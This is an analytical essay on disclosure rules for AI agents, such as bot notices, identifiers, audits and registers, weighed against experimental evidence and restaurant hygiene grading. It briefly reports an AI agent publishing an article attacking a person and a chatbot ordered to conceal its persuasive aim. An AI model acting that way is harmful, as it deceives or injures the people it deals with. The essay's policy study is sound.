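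Amap's experience is good evidence for this approach. Swarmchasers recorded 2,818 attempts to get its data, and The Straits Times reports that most of them failed or ran into login screens, blank results or pages meant for bots. The researchers found no sign that the agents had broken through Amap's main defences, although the agents did get some information from other websites that held copies. Amap therefore had most of the protection it needed before anyone knew whose agents they were.

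Limits on each account are less effective against an operator who can open a thousand accounts. To prevent this, the site needs some evidence that the accounts belong to different people, which again raises the problem of identification and its threat to privacy. Strict limits also inconvenience honest customers, such as a teacher who wants 30 tickets for a school trip.

Limiting visitors also does little for people who are not using the website. GitHub could have capped how much crabby-rathbun posted, but one article was enough to attack Shambaugh. He needed somebody to take the article down and stop the agent, and a cap would not have helped him find that person. Limits are a good substitute for identifiers against overload, scraping or bulk buying, but not where a single action can do the harm.

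### The share that nobody has measured

Real gaps in what companies publish support the case for compulsory disclosure, but opponents can point to a New York law with loose definitions and weak enforcement that produced very little. Both sides could support their arguments better if they knew how many of the agents that cause harm can be traced to somebody responsible. That figure also matters to people who would rely on liability, because operators have little reason to take care if few victims can identify them.

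Known cases cannot show how often hidden agents and their operators are found, because they leave out every agent that nobody noticed. A trial could measure this. Volunteers would send agents, some openly and some in disguise, to websites that had agreed to take part. Investigators who had not been told which visitors were agents would try to identify them and the people who sent them. The organisers would know the answers, so they could count the agents that the investigators missed and the people they wrongly accused. Repeating the trial with signatures, and again with a register of operators, would show how much each one helps. The trial would need to include private copies of open programs as well as commercial products, because the dispute is largely about whether anyone can find the people who run private copies.

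## Does disclosure change what people and companies do?

Disclosure protects people only if someone acts on it, such as a customer who hangs up or shops elsewhere, or a company that fixes its product because outsiders can see its flaws. Researchers have studied how individuals respond mainly through experiments with chatbots, and how companies respond mainly by tracking what they did after a bad result became public.

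### Customers and players who knew they faced a machine

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) describes a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers each received a scripted sales call from a human worker or a chatbot. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it said at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

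Sales fell less when the chatbot identified itself as a bot later in the conversation, but the EU now requires notice at first contact. The customers came from a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. Notice is meant to influence people's decisions, and it may have led some of these customers to miss a product they would have liked and others to avoid one they did not need.

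In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues separated the effect of playing with a bot from the effect of believing that one's partner is a bot. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. About half played with a person and half with a bot that learned as it played. The researchers told roughly half of each group the truth about their partner and lied to the rest.

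Bots were better than people at keeping a partner cooperating, but only when the partner thought they were human. Knowing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the bots' advantage. Players' distrust did not fade over the 50 rounds. The researchers told another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made no difference.

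Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues therefore ask whether people might agree to let some machines hide that they are machines, much as orchestras audition musicians behind a screen. People would have to agree to this as a general policy, because a machine that asked for permission to pass as human would reveal that it was a machine. The idea is more attractive for the prisoner's dilemma than for sales, because cooperation benefits both players, whereas a sales bot that closes more deals may leave customers worse off.

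A more recent experiment suggests that people who send an agent openly labelled as AI to negotiate may get a worse deal. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) put 2,234 people in the United States into groups of three. Each group had 12 points to divide, and any two players could make a deal without the third. Every player was human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. In groups with both labels, the "AI" players earned £0.73 a round on average and the "human" players £0.88, a gap of about 18%. The "AI" players were included in slightly fewer deals, but most of the gap came from the smaller shares they received when included.

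The researchers told some groups that the AI was acting for a person. They had expected this to reduce the penalty, but the penalty hardly changed. The experiment cannot show whether players thought an AI deserved less or expected it to accept less. Real agents may also bargain differently from people, so the result shows only the effect of the label.

Labels do not always have this effect. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that when players saw only anonymous totals, the group's behaviour predicted cooperation but partner labels did not. A review, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), finds that AI does not consistently strengthen or weaken cooperation. None of these experiments had people encounter a physical robot, so they are a poor guide to how pedestrians would respond to a label on a delivery cart.

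### Why a label can lower trust and leave persuasion intact

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans on whether labeling an argument as AI-written makes it less convincing. Everyone read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some readers were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. On average, the arguments raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose almost exactly as much among readers who saw the AI label as among those who saw no label, although nearly all who saw the AI label believed it.

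Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, repeated the test with a live conversation in the week before the EU's duty of notice took effect. A chatbot argued for a policy with 1,500 British adults, who saw one of three versions of the screen:

| What people saw | Average rise in support, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label before and during the chat | 13.1 points |
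| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The researchers had decided in advance to treat any effect of the label smaller than 3.7 points as negligible, and they could rule out a larger one. Almost 98% of those who saw only the label remembered it afterwards, so few had overlooked it. The third version quoted the chatbot's real instructions, including an order to hide that it was trying to persuade. This version halved the chatbot's persuasive effect, and people who saw it also wanted harsher penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

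One explanation is that the label told people nothing new, since at least 98% knew they were talking to an AI even without it. That cannot explain the earlier American result, because only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written the argument and 39% thought a person had. The kind of argument is a better explanation there. The AI supplied evidence and cited experts, and readers can weigh evidence without trusting whoever presents it. A customer buying a financial product over the phone has to rely much more on the seller's word.

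An AI label can also make people rate a message lower without reducing its influence on them. In a survey of 3,861 people, an AI label on a news article about a proposed policy made readers think the article was less accurate but did not change their support for the policy. This may partly explain why earlier studies disagree. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated arguments with an AI label as less persuasive than identical ones with a human label, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured how much people's opinions changed.

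A label might still reduce persuasion by making people end the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot, but people approached by a real campaign could leave immediately. The results are therefore only weak evidence against notices on unwanted calls and messages, but stronger evidence that people who stay to listen need to know what the machine is trying to achieve. Similarly, some readers of the attack on Scott Shambaugh sided with the agent even though they could find out it was a machine.

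*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also found that exposing an agent's manipulation made people change their beliefs less and trust the agent less. At the end of the experiment, everyone learned the agent's real incentive, and trust in AI in general fell even among those who had seen no warning. This fits Dennett's comparison with counterfeit money.

Outsiders cannot easily check an operator's description of its machine's purpose, though this is mostly not a problem when the operator discloses only that it is a machine. A campaign could describe its chatbot as "providing information" and keep the chatbot's instructions secret. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such statements to be binding and open to audit. They also warn that the statements may have less effect as people get used to them.

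### The penalty for honesty

If telling customers that they are dealing with a machine drives them away, an operator has a reason not to tell them. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona studied a closely related problem, how much trust people lose by admitting that they used AI in their work. *The transparency dilemma* (2025) reports their 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after learning that they had used AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Familiarity with AI did not remove the effect.

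In a later article, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann trace the loss of trust to the belief that people who use AI work in an unusual way, are less committed to the job and do not present their own judgement. They point out that the penalty falls on people who follow a disclosure rule, even if their work is as good as anyone else's, and encourages others to conceal their use of AI.

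Being found out is worse. In University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), the two researchers explain that trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the use of AI. Whether honesty pays therefore depends on the chance of exposure. If disclosure costs *D*, exposure costs *E* and the chance of exposure is *p*, an operator that cares only about its reputation will hide when

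*p* × *E* < *D*

Suppose a designer would lose 20% of a client's trust by disclosing and 40% by being exposed. On average, hiding preserves more trust if the chance of exposure is below one in two. If the chance is only one in five, exposure would have to destroy all of the client's trust for disclosure to be as good a choice as hiding. A fine for hiding can make disclosure the better choice, but only if the authorities find enough of the people who hide.

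Requiring every seller to disclose its bots also reduces the sales a company loses by disclosing. A company whose sales bots identify themselves loses most of its sales to a rival whose bots do not. If both have to disclose, neither gains on the other, though both may lose business to companies that employ people. This argument supports a compulsory notice better than a voluntary one, and it depends on enforcement.

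### Companies that outsiders named

A company may respond to exposure even if its customers never read the findings. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Their audit, *Gender Shades*, found that the products of IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. They sent the companies the results in December and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018.

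Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered. The table shows the difference in error rates between the group each product served worst and the group it served best, in percentage points:

| Company | Named in the first audit | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
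| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini think that naming several competitors at once helped, because none wanted to be the one that had not improved. IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced their updates, so the timing was probably not a coincidence.

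The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is not conclusive because nobody had tested their products in 2017, so they may have improved too. The test also covered only one task. A US government study in 2019 found that many face recognition programs were still 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two different people if they were Asian or African American than if they were white.

The second test was valuable partly because the companies' own figures were not comparable. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the researchers measured almost 17%. IBM had counted only answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. The audit also had an unwanted side effect, as IBM tried to make its data more varied by collecting Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to take part in face recognition research.

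Since 2025, some makers of agents and robots have also acted on outsiders' findings. Unitree announced repairs to its G1 robot, Tencent said it was tightening the monitoring of its agents, and OpenAI extended its monitoring of models in training. These cases suggest that public exposure can prompt changes to today's agents and robots, as it did with the simpler software of 2018. But the evidence of change is mostly the companies' own statements, and IBM's figures show why someone should repeat the tests.

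### What restaurant grades did and did not achieve

Supporters of disclosure have long cited the hygiene grades in the windows of Los Angeles restaurants. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. Two months later the county began giving each restaurant a card with a letter grade after its inspection. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could see the results.

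In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie compared inspections, tax records and hospital admissions from before and after the introduction of restaurant grade cards. They found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue had not depended on its score, but afterward an A brought in 5% more than a B. They also reported that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

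The fall in illness mattered most to their argument. Scores can rise because kitchens get cleaner or because inspectors become more generous, and only the hospital figures suggested that the kitchens had become cleaner. Researchers in other fields, and governments planning similar schemes, relied on the result for years.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, later used better data to show that the evidence that restaurant grades reduced illness did not hold up. California's largest recorded salmonella outbreak had hit the south of the state before grading began, so illness was likely to fall afterwards with or without the grades. When they ran the same calculation for other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. An earlier version, Ho, Ashwood and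 Handan-Nader (2017), *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, adds that a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions. Chance can therefore easily look like success in a short study, while more careful methods could miss even a large benefit.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their finding that illness fell in Los Angeles compared with California as a whole. They conceded that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. Restaurant chains, for instance, might have raised their standards across the region. But the outbreak explains the same pattern more simply, so the hospital figures do not show that the grades made people healthier, although they may have done so.

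The evidence that customers pay attention is stronger. In San Francisco, posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced intention to buy by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received a warning were less likely to receive another. The city already had the information, but it had more effect when it appeared where people were choosing a restaurant.

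Grades are also only as reliable as the inspections behind them. *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. Many restaurants don't publish their grades when they have the choice. After Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced voluntary grades in 2011, only 58% of inspections led to a grade online (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, *Incomplete Disclosure*, 2016).

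### When disclosure is likely to work

Disclosure had the clearest effects where the information was simple, the reader had a choice, and a named party had something to lose. A diner can read a restaurant's letter grade at a glance and eat elsewhere. A business buying face recognition could compare Microsoft with IBM, and neither company wanted to come last. San Francisco's supervisors reversed their vote on lethal robots while they could still change it and voters knew who they were. The chatbot experiments indicate that the information must also be new to the reader, and the restaurant inspections indicate that someone other than the seller must check it.

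The main proposals meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Proposal | Simple to use | The reader has a choice | A named party has something to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a caller is a machine | Yes | Yes, to hang up | Only if the notice names the operator |
| Number plate on a delivery robot | Yes | Only whether to complain | Yes, if the company is easy to find |
| Verified identifier on an agent | Yes, for a website's software | Yes, to refuse the agent | Only if somebody has checked who runs it |
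| Activity log | No, it takes an investigator | Only if the investigator can impose a penalty | Yes, once the log leads to the operator |
| Audit that compares named products | Yes, with a short summary | Yes, for customers | Yes |
| Public register of government software | Rarely | Voters do, but someone claiming benefits does not | Only if officials answer for the results |

Published audits that compare products by name come closest to changing what people and companies do, and they require little effort from the public because a few experts do the reading. A notice that only says the speaker is an AI works well for unwanted sales calls but poorly for political persuasion, where the listener needs to know the speaker's aim. People can act on logs and registers only after a regulator, journalist or court has turned them into something usable.

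Identifiers for agents look promising by these standards because a website's software can read a code instantly and turn an agent away. But none of these studies tested them. A large platform could do so by requiring identifiers for some kinds of transaction several months before others and comparing the rates of abuse.

The dispute over restaurant grades shows what could go wrong with such a test. If 1% of orders are fraudulent and identifiers prevent a fifth of the fraud, the platform would need about 35,000 orders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For an abuse that affects one order in 100,000, it would need about 35 million orders in each group. The test should therefore start with common abuses such as spam and fraudulent orders. Rare disasters should be studied with other methods. The test should also count abuse on neighbouring platforms, in case fraudsters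 move there.
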